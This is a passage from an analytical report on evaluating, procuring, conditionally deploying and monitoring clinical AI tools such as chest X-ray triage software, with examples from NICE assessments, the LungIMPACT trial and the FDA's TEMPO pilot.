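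However, LungIMPACT did not test the software as a second reader, which may be a more valuable use. The 53 patients with cancer whose X-rays only the AI had called abnormal waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis. If a second look had brought forward even some of those diagnoses, patients might have gained far more than they did from a reordered queue. By July 2026, 64 trusts were using the software and it supported one in three chest X-rays in England (Civil Service World, *Healing 'pilotitis'*, 2026), so there is plenty of opportunity to test it as a second reader.

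### Whether buyers have a good defence

A manager with three weeks of unread X-rays could fairly argue that patients are being harmed now and that a perfect study would arrive too late. By the earlier estimate, delaying the X-ray tool for two months of testing would lead to about 0.2 additional deaths at a hospital that takes 10,000 of these X-rays a year. The argument is strongest for tools that are ready to use immediately, but few are. The English trusts spent most of a year or longer on contracts, approvals and computer connections, and they could have run a test on archived X-rays during that time, so testing need not have added two months.

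Staff shortages are a reason to buy an AI tool only if patients are waiting mainly for their scans to be read. A hospital can check this in its own records before it speaks to a vendor. If patients are mostly waiting for the scanner, extra false alarms that lead to more scans will make them wait longer. The Royal College of Radiologists also warns, in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, its response to a trial of AI in breast screening, that the technology will not remove the immediate need for more radiologists.

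Some tools do little harm when they fail. A program that predicts missed appointments, for example, doesn't need a study of patients' survival. Software that reorders a queue delays the patients it clears, though it can seem harmless because a radiologist still reads every image. In LungIMPACT, the AI cleared 55 of the 558 patients with lung cancer. That delay hardly matters when the backlog is two days, but it could when the backlog is six weeks.

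A hospital also cannot run a trial of every product. At 10,000 X-rays a year, a single hospital would need 2,600 years to enrol the 26 million patients required to measure the X-ray tool's effect on deaths. No hospital can be expected to run that trial alone, but it should still check the tool's accuracy on about 7,000 old X-rays, a much smaller job. An independent hospital with no statistician may be unable to do even that, and its best course is to share the work with similar hospitals or wait for their results.

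Health services can also run trials that hospitals can't. According to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026), a £10 million programme will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, or about £14 per woman. The chest programme spent twice as much in total without a randomised comparison. Its trusts started at different times, so NHS England could have drawn lots for the order and run a stepped-wedge trial. Some trusts that were ready would have had to wait, but many waited anyway.

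### What certificates cover

Several schemes now offer to assure buyers about AI, and they check different things:

| Scheme | Whom it covers | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (England) | Digital products offered to the NHS | Clinical safety documents, data protection, cybersecurity, connection to other systems, ease of use |
| ARCH-AI (American College of Radiology) | Imaging departments | Whether the department has a group in charge of AI, a list of its tools, and procedures for choosing, testing and monitoring them |
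| ISO/IEC 42001 (international) | Any organisation that makes or uses AI | Policies, responsibilities and risk assessments |

URAC, an American accreditor, introduced an accreditation for developers and users of health care AI in 2025. The same year, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance with the Coalition for Health AI on using AI responsibly, and planned a voluntary certification based on it.

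None of these schemes shows that a particular product finds lung cancer. ARCH-AI probably helps patients most, because a department that tests and monitors its tools may catch a bad one. A vendor's ISO certificate shows that the company manages its work in an orderly way, but not that its tools are accurate.

### Questions for the vendor

A buying committee should put its questions in writing and send the same ones to every vendor. For the X-ray tool, these would go a long way:

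| Question | Answer that should stop the purchase |
|---|---|
| Does the permission to sell cover our patients, our users and the way we will act on a flag? | Our use falls outside it |
| How many cancers and how many other patients were in the test, and what were the results at the threshold we would use? | The vendor gives only an AUC, or percentages without the counts |
| How did you choose the test patients, and did any of them supply training data? | The vendor doesn't know |
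| May we run this version on our own old X-rays before signing? | No |
| Which hospitals use it now, has any stopped, and may we speak to them alone? | The vendor refuses to name any |
| How many X-rays did it reject, and how many cancers did it miss? | None |

The committee should treat a company that lacks a study differently from one that refuses a test. A small company with a new tool may have no prospective results, and a hospital could still buy the tool for a limited use in which a radiologist reads every X-ray first. A company that won't allow a test on old images is asking the hospital to rely entirely on the company's own figures. That refusal should stop a purchase, because any sizable test finds some errors and the hospital would not see them before buying.

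### Contract terms

The contract should fix these points before any money changes hands, while the vendor still wants the sale:

- The hospital owns a complete record of every score, flag, rejected image and software version, in a format it can analyse, and keeps it after the contract ends.
- The vendor gives at least 60 days' notice of any update that could change results, and the old version keeps running until the hospital has repeated its test. Urgent security fixes are an exception, with the repeat test afterwards.
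- The hospital may test the product whenever it likes and publish the results under the product's name. The vendor may see a draft for 30 days to correct facts and protect trade secrets, but has no veto.
- The hospital can leave without penalty if accuracy falls below an agreed minimum, and the vendor must help it return to its old system if the company fails or withdraws the product.
- The vendor may use the hospital's images to develop its products only if the contract says so, and must keep the hospital's test set out of its training data.

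A growing number of sellers already agree to notify customers of changes, hold a version fixed and test again after major updates, according to *AI Governance Helps Hospitals Turn Stalled Pilots Into Fast-Track ROI*, a Newswire press release for a market survey. A hospital could also tie part of the fee to accuracy, but it would need to allow a wide margin for chance. With 200 cancers a year and a true sensitivity of 90%, the measured sensitivity could easily fall between 86% and 94%.

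A federal rule has helped American buyers of records systems somewhat by requiring developers to give users information for evaluating AI tools. In December 2025 the government proposed dropping the AI part of that rule, so a hospital should require the same disclosures in its contract.

A small hospital buying alone may have to accept the vendor's standard contract. Buying through a group gives it more bargaining power, as in England, where 16 suppliers were competing for a few networks. Terms are harder to negotiate for a model that came with the records system, because the hospital signed that contract years ago and can't realistically threaten to change systems over one sepsis alert. The hospital can still test the model on its own records and switch it off if the results are poor.

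## Deploying on condition that more evidence is gathered

Some evidence about a tool can only come from using it. Before the chest X-ray tool goes live, the hospital can test it on old images and watch radiologists try it for a few weeks. But it can't learn how they will respond to the tool's flags in two years, or whether patients will start treatment sooner. One answer is to start using the tool on condition that somebody collects the missing evidence.

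That is defensible if four things are true:

- Another step in the patient's care catches the tool's mistakes.
- The hospital can switch the tool off and return to its old way of working.
- The buyer has written down what evidence is missing and what result would be good enough.
- A named person has the money to collect that evidence by a fixed date.

The X-ray tool meets the first condition if a radiologist records her own opinion of every X-ray before she sees the flag. She still finds the cancers she would have found without the tool, and the main harm is extra CT scans. The tool fails this condition if it clears X-rays that nobody else reads. The second condition is harder to meet than it looks, because a hospital that has let two radiologists leave can't easily return to working without the tool. Lovell, Barnish and colleagues (2025), in *NICE’s early value assessment*, write that a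 health service also rarely recovers what it spent on training and computer links, and may have to pay more to remove the product.

They also point out that when a health service waits for firm evidence, the company bears the cost, and patients miss out if the tool works. If the service adopts the tool early and it fails, other patients are worse off because the money spent on it was not available for their care.

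### Early value assessment in England

NICE began making early value assessments in 2022 and now calls them early-use assessments. An outside academic team reviews the evidence, and within about six months a committee decides whether the NHS may use each product while more evidence comes in, may use it only in research, or should not use it. The company usually has three years to collect the evidence and must report its progress every year.

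The committees usually recommend at least some use. *NICE Evaluations of AI and Digital Technologies* (Harmala, Unwin and colleagues) counts 27 published evaluations, of which 23 recommended at least some access. In 15 of them, the essential evidence gaps included whether the technology worked better than usual care or worked for long enough. *Learning While Using* (Wong and McArthur) found that 11 of the 12 assessments published in the year to June 2026 recommended at least one product, though only 41 of the 89 products passed.

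DERM, one of the approved products, assesses photographs of suspicious skin lesions. According to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*, the committee's draft advice was to do more research first, but it later changed this to "use and learn". Clinics may use DERM only while they are producing the evidence in NICE's plan. A dermatologist reviews every lesion that DERM calls cancerous or pre-cancerous. NICE's *AI skin cancer detection system gets green light for conditional NHS use* describes a further check for patients with black or brown skin, because DERM's accuracy is less certain for them. Other patients whose lesions DERM calls benign leave the urgent pathway with written advice. A missed melanoma in this group may be discovered only if the patient returns, so the first condition is weak for them.

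CaRi-Heart analyses CT scans of the heart for inflammation around the arteries and estimates the risk of dying of heart disease. In March 2023, NICE's *CaRi-Heart for predicting cardiac risk in suspected coronary artery disease* restricted it to research. The software predicted risk better than a model based on ordinary risk factors, but the main study used German patients, and nobody knew how doctors would act on the result or whether patients would benefit.

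NICE's *Review decision* (2025) describes the evidence the company submitted. In 3,393 British patients, the software predicted cardiac deaths, although it seemed to overestimate the risk in people with blocked arteries. In a separate exercise at four NHS trusts, doctors wrote down a treatment plan for each of 744 patients, saw the CaRi-Heart report, and changed the plan for 45% of them, mostly by starting a statin or raising the dose. This design tends to exaggerate how much a result changes doctors' plans.

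There was still no direct evidence of the software's effect on patients' health. The company's model combined the changes in prescriptions with results from old statin trials, and predicted 12% fewer cardiac deaths if everyone took their tablets. At £700 a scan, the model estimated a cost of about £3,200 per quality-adjusted life year, and no more than about £6,600 under less favourable assumptions. But NICE had widened its advice on statins in December 2023, so more of these patients may now get the drugs without the software.

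On 2 December 2026, NICE recommended CaRi-Heart for everyone who has a cardiac CT scan after chest pain, according to NIHR Oxford Biomedical Research Centre's *Groundbreaking AI technology that predicts heart attack risk approved for NHS use*. The centre backed the research, and the company that makes CaRi-Heart is a University of Oxford spin-out. The process took three years and nine months and produced a proper British validation, which many tools never get, but it relied on a model to estimate the effect on deaths.

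### TEMPO and payment for results

Under the FDA's pilot scheme, TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes), selected companies can ask the agency not to enforce requirements such as authorisation before sale while they collect data on their devices in use. Mondaq reports that companies can also ask for relief from the federal rules on informed consent and ethics review of research.

FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) names the first company, Dexcom, whose glucose-monitoring programme is partly meant to help screen for diabetes. The agency says it has not yet evaluated how effective devices in the pilot are for these uses. The notice gives no deadline, sample size or minimum result, so on the public record TEMPO does not meet the third and fourth conditions. MedTech Dive reports that another participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural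 therapy by telephone through an AI voice agent, so there may be no clinician to catch a mistake. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2025) complained that the pilot was also vague about what companies would gain.

TEMPO devices are for patients in ACCESS, a ten-year Medicare programme that began in July 2026. Landi (2026), in *CMS extends ACCESS model to more chronic conditions*, explains that ACCESS pays for patients' results instead of for each service. This gives companies a reason to measure outcomes, which ordinary American payment does not. These outcomes are still poor evidence about any one tool, because patients who join when their blood sugar is unusually high will tend to improve anyway, and the payment doesn't show whether the software, the coaching or a new drug caused any improvement.

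From 2016, Medicare also paid for brain scans for amyloid, a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease, but only for people in a national study called IDEAS. Gil Rabinovici and colleagues reported in 2019 that doctors changed their care plans for about 60% of more than 11,000 patients. Because Medicare had tied payment to data collection, the team could later compare hospital admissions with those of similar people who had not been scanned. Scanned patients had fewer admissions, but the difference was smaller than the 10% the team had set as its target.

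### Monitoring step by step

Suppose the X-ray tool found 90% of cancers and cleared 90% of other patients in the hospital's own test. With 10,000 X-rays a year, 200 of them showing cancer, the hospital could run these checks:

| Check | How often | What should prompt an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Number of flags | Weekly | Fewer than 9 or more than 36, when 22 is normal |
| CT results of flagged patients | Monthly | Fewer than 5 cancers, when 15 is normal |
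| Random sample of cleared X-rays, reread by a radiologist | Monthly | Any cancer visible on the image |
| All patients matched to the cancer registry | Every six months | The tool missed 18 or more of the latest 100 cancers |
| Predicted risk against observed risk | Every six months | A gap wider than the limit set before launch |
| The same figures by age, sex, ethnicity and X-ray machine | Yearly | One group does clearly worse |

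Counting the X-rays the software flags each week is quick because nobody has to wait for a diagnosis. The counts reveal when the software works poorly with a new X-ray machine, but they are a poor measure of missed cancers. If sensitivity fell from 90% to 60%, the weekly count would drop only from about 22 to 21.

The hospital therefore has to check cleared patients too, although a random sample of them will often contain no cancers. The registry finds more of the missed cases, but a year late. Experts can instead review the X-rays on which the AI and the radiologist disagree, but this takes a lot of work. Clinical Services Journal's *AI-driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis* reports that the two disagreed on 30% of X-rays in the LungIMPACT trial, and experts had to review about 28,000 X-rays.

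The rule in the registry row is a stopping rule, and it is useful because it is set before launch, when nobody yet has a reason to explain away a bad result. If the tool's sensitivity is still 90%, it will miss 18 or more of 100 cancers, and so trigger the rule, only 1% of the time. The rule is triggered 73% of the time if sensitivity has dropped to 80%, and 96% of the time if it has dropped to 75%. Ten checks over five years raise the chance of stopping a sound tool to about 10%, so the first breach should suspend the tool and start an inquiry, not end the contract.

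Performance in subgroups is the hardest to monitor because a small group may have only a couple of dozen cancers a year. Hospitals using the same product therefore need to pool their data.

Accuracy can drift without any fault in the software. Sharon Davis and colleagues (2017) used 2003 admissions to American veterans' hospitals to build seven models that predict kidney injury, then tested them on admissions from the following nine years. The models continued to rank patients well, but all of them increasingly overestimated the risk. A hospital that tracked only the AUC, which measures ranking, would have missed this. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) uses a CUSUM chart, which keeps a running total of errors, to look for the same kind of decay during the pandemic in a calculator that predicts nausea after surgery. The chart raises an alarm when the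 total passes a limit, so staff don't have to wait for a full batch of patients.

National databases of device problems are no substitute for gathering this evidence. Jessica Handley and colleagues (2024) read 429 reports about AI devices in the FDA's database and judged that 108 might involve the AI and that 148 contained too little information to tell.

### When success looks like failure

Monitoring becomes misleading once clinicians act on a prediction and prevent the event. For example, a tool that predicts hospital readmission within 30 days flags 200 of 1,000 patients. After launch, nurses telephone everyone it flags, and the calls prevent half of the readmissions that would have occurred in this group.

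| | Before the calls | After the calls |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients readmitted | 80 of 200 | 40 of 200 |
| Cleared patients readmitted | 40 of 800 | 40 of 800 |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 67% | 50% |
| Specificity | 86% | 83% |
| All readmissions | 120 | 80 |

Every accuracy figure gets worse because the tool helped 40 people. A stopping rule based on sensitivity would switch it off.

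A tool can also look more accurate after deployment because it did harm. Suppose it flags 200 patients as likely to die, and 80 of them would die with full treatment. If doctors withhold intensive care from them and 120 die, the tool's positive predictive value rises from 40% to 60%. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) proves a related result, that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is not useful for treatment decisions. At each level of predicted risk, patients have the same outcomes as before, so acting on the predictions has changed nothing for them.

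Retraining makes this worse. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) explains that a model retrained on successfully treated patients learns to predict a low risk for them. In the example, it would predict a risk of 20%. If the hospital's threshold for flagging patients is 25%, the model would stop flagging these patients, the nurses would stop calling them, and the 40 readmissions would return.

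Checking accuracy only among the flagged patients whom nurses failed to reach is not enough, because those patients may be sicker or more isolated than the rest. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* shows that valid monitoring is possible if, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, treatment does not depend on anything else that affects the outcome, but a hospital can rarely be sure of this. It is safer to record who received the intervention and track the outcome itself, in this case total readmissions, which fell from 120 to 80. Preferably, the hospital would compare the results with those from wards randomly assigned to start later.

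The X-ray tool is less affected by this problem, because a CT scan doesn't remove a cancer. But patients the tool doesn't flag are less likely to get a CT scan, and this verification bias will make its recent sensitivity look too high until the cancers it missed are diagnosed.

### New versions

In the United States, a manufacturer can release certain updates without a new submission if the FDA has approved a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes each intended change, how the manufacturer will make and test it, and its risks. The X-ray tool's maker could use a plan to retrain the tool on images from new brands of X-ray machine, provided that the retrained tool still passed a test fixed in advance. The device must keep its intended use, so the maker could not use the plan to start reading children's X-rays or to remove the radiologist.

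Pennic (2026), in *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*, reports that a telehealth industry group also wants such plans for generative AI. They are harder to apply there, because a change to the underlying language model can alter answers on any subject.

Approval of a plan does not tell a hospital whether the new version works on its patients. How much to repeat depends on the change:

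| Change | Evidence the hospital needs |
|---|---|
| Security fix | Identical scores on stored images |
| Retraining or a new threshold | A new local accuracy test, including which cancers the two versions disagree about |
| A new way of displaying flags | A short live study with clinicians |
| New patients, a new disease or less human checking | New studies, as for a new product |

Disagreements between versions matter because two versions can each find 180 of 200 cancers and still miss different ones. The hospital should also compare each new version with the one it first tested, because small losses can add up over several updates, much as they do from one predicate device to the next.

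### When the promised evidence never comes

The strongest argument against conditional use is that the condition tends to lapse. Ian Reynolds and colleagues (2014) examined 223 studies that the FDA had ordered for 158 devices as a condition of approval between 2005 and 2011. The agency had never issued a warning letter or a penalty over a late study.

The English scheme has similar weaknesses. By May 2025, NICE had published 21 early value assessments and recommended evidence collection in 19, and Lovell and colleagues report that collection was not complete for any of them. Most had three years, so this was not yet a failure. But there are no agreed quality standards for the data, a company that collects poor data risks little beyond a less favourable assessment later, and the only round of public funding had supported seven projects. Lovell and colleagues fear a repeat of what happened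 with drugs, where companies often failed to supply the data they had agreed to collect. NICE can withdraw its guidance, but by then hospitals may depend on the product.

CaRi-Heart's company did deliver the evidence, and it had a strong incentive to, because the NHS would not buy the product for routine use until it did. A company whose product is already in use has less to gain from a study that might go badly. One case can't prove this, but it is a reason to prefer research-only use when the first two conditions are in doubt.

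Naming the gaps and finding money may not be enough to get the missing evidence. In 2023 NICE let hospitals already using chest X-ray software continue only under an evaluation framework and with a clinician reviewing the images. The evidence it asked for included the time to a CT scan and to diagnosis. The government meant its £21 million fund to help fill these gaps, but many hospitals could not supply the data. LungIMPACT did provide evidence on time, finding that the median wait for a CT scan was 53 days with or without AI prioritisation.

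Lovell and colleagues propose setting quality standards and fixed timelines, and calculating before the study starts whether its likely results are worth their cost, including the cost of reversing the decision. A hospital can also collect its baseline figures before the software goes live, keep some sites without the tool until the comparison is complete, and hold back part of the fee until the data arrive. It can write an expiry date into the approval, so that use ends unless the hospital renews it. The hospital may occasionally lose a useful tool this way because a registry was slow, so the committee should be able to grant one short extension and publish the reason.
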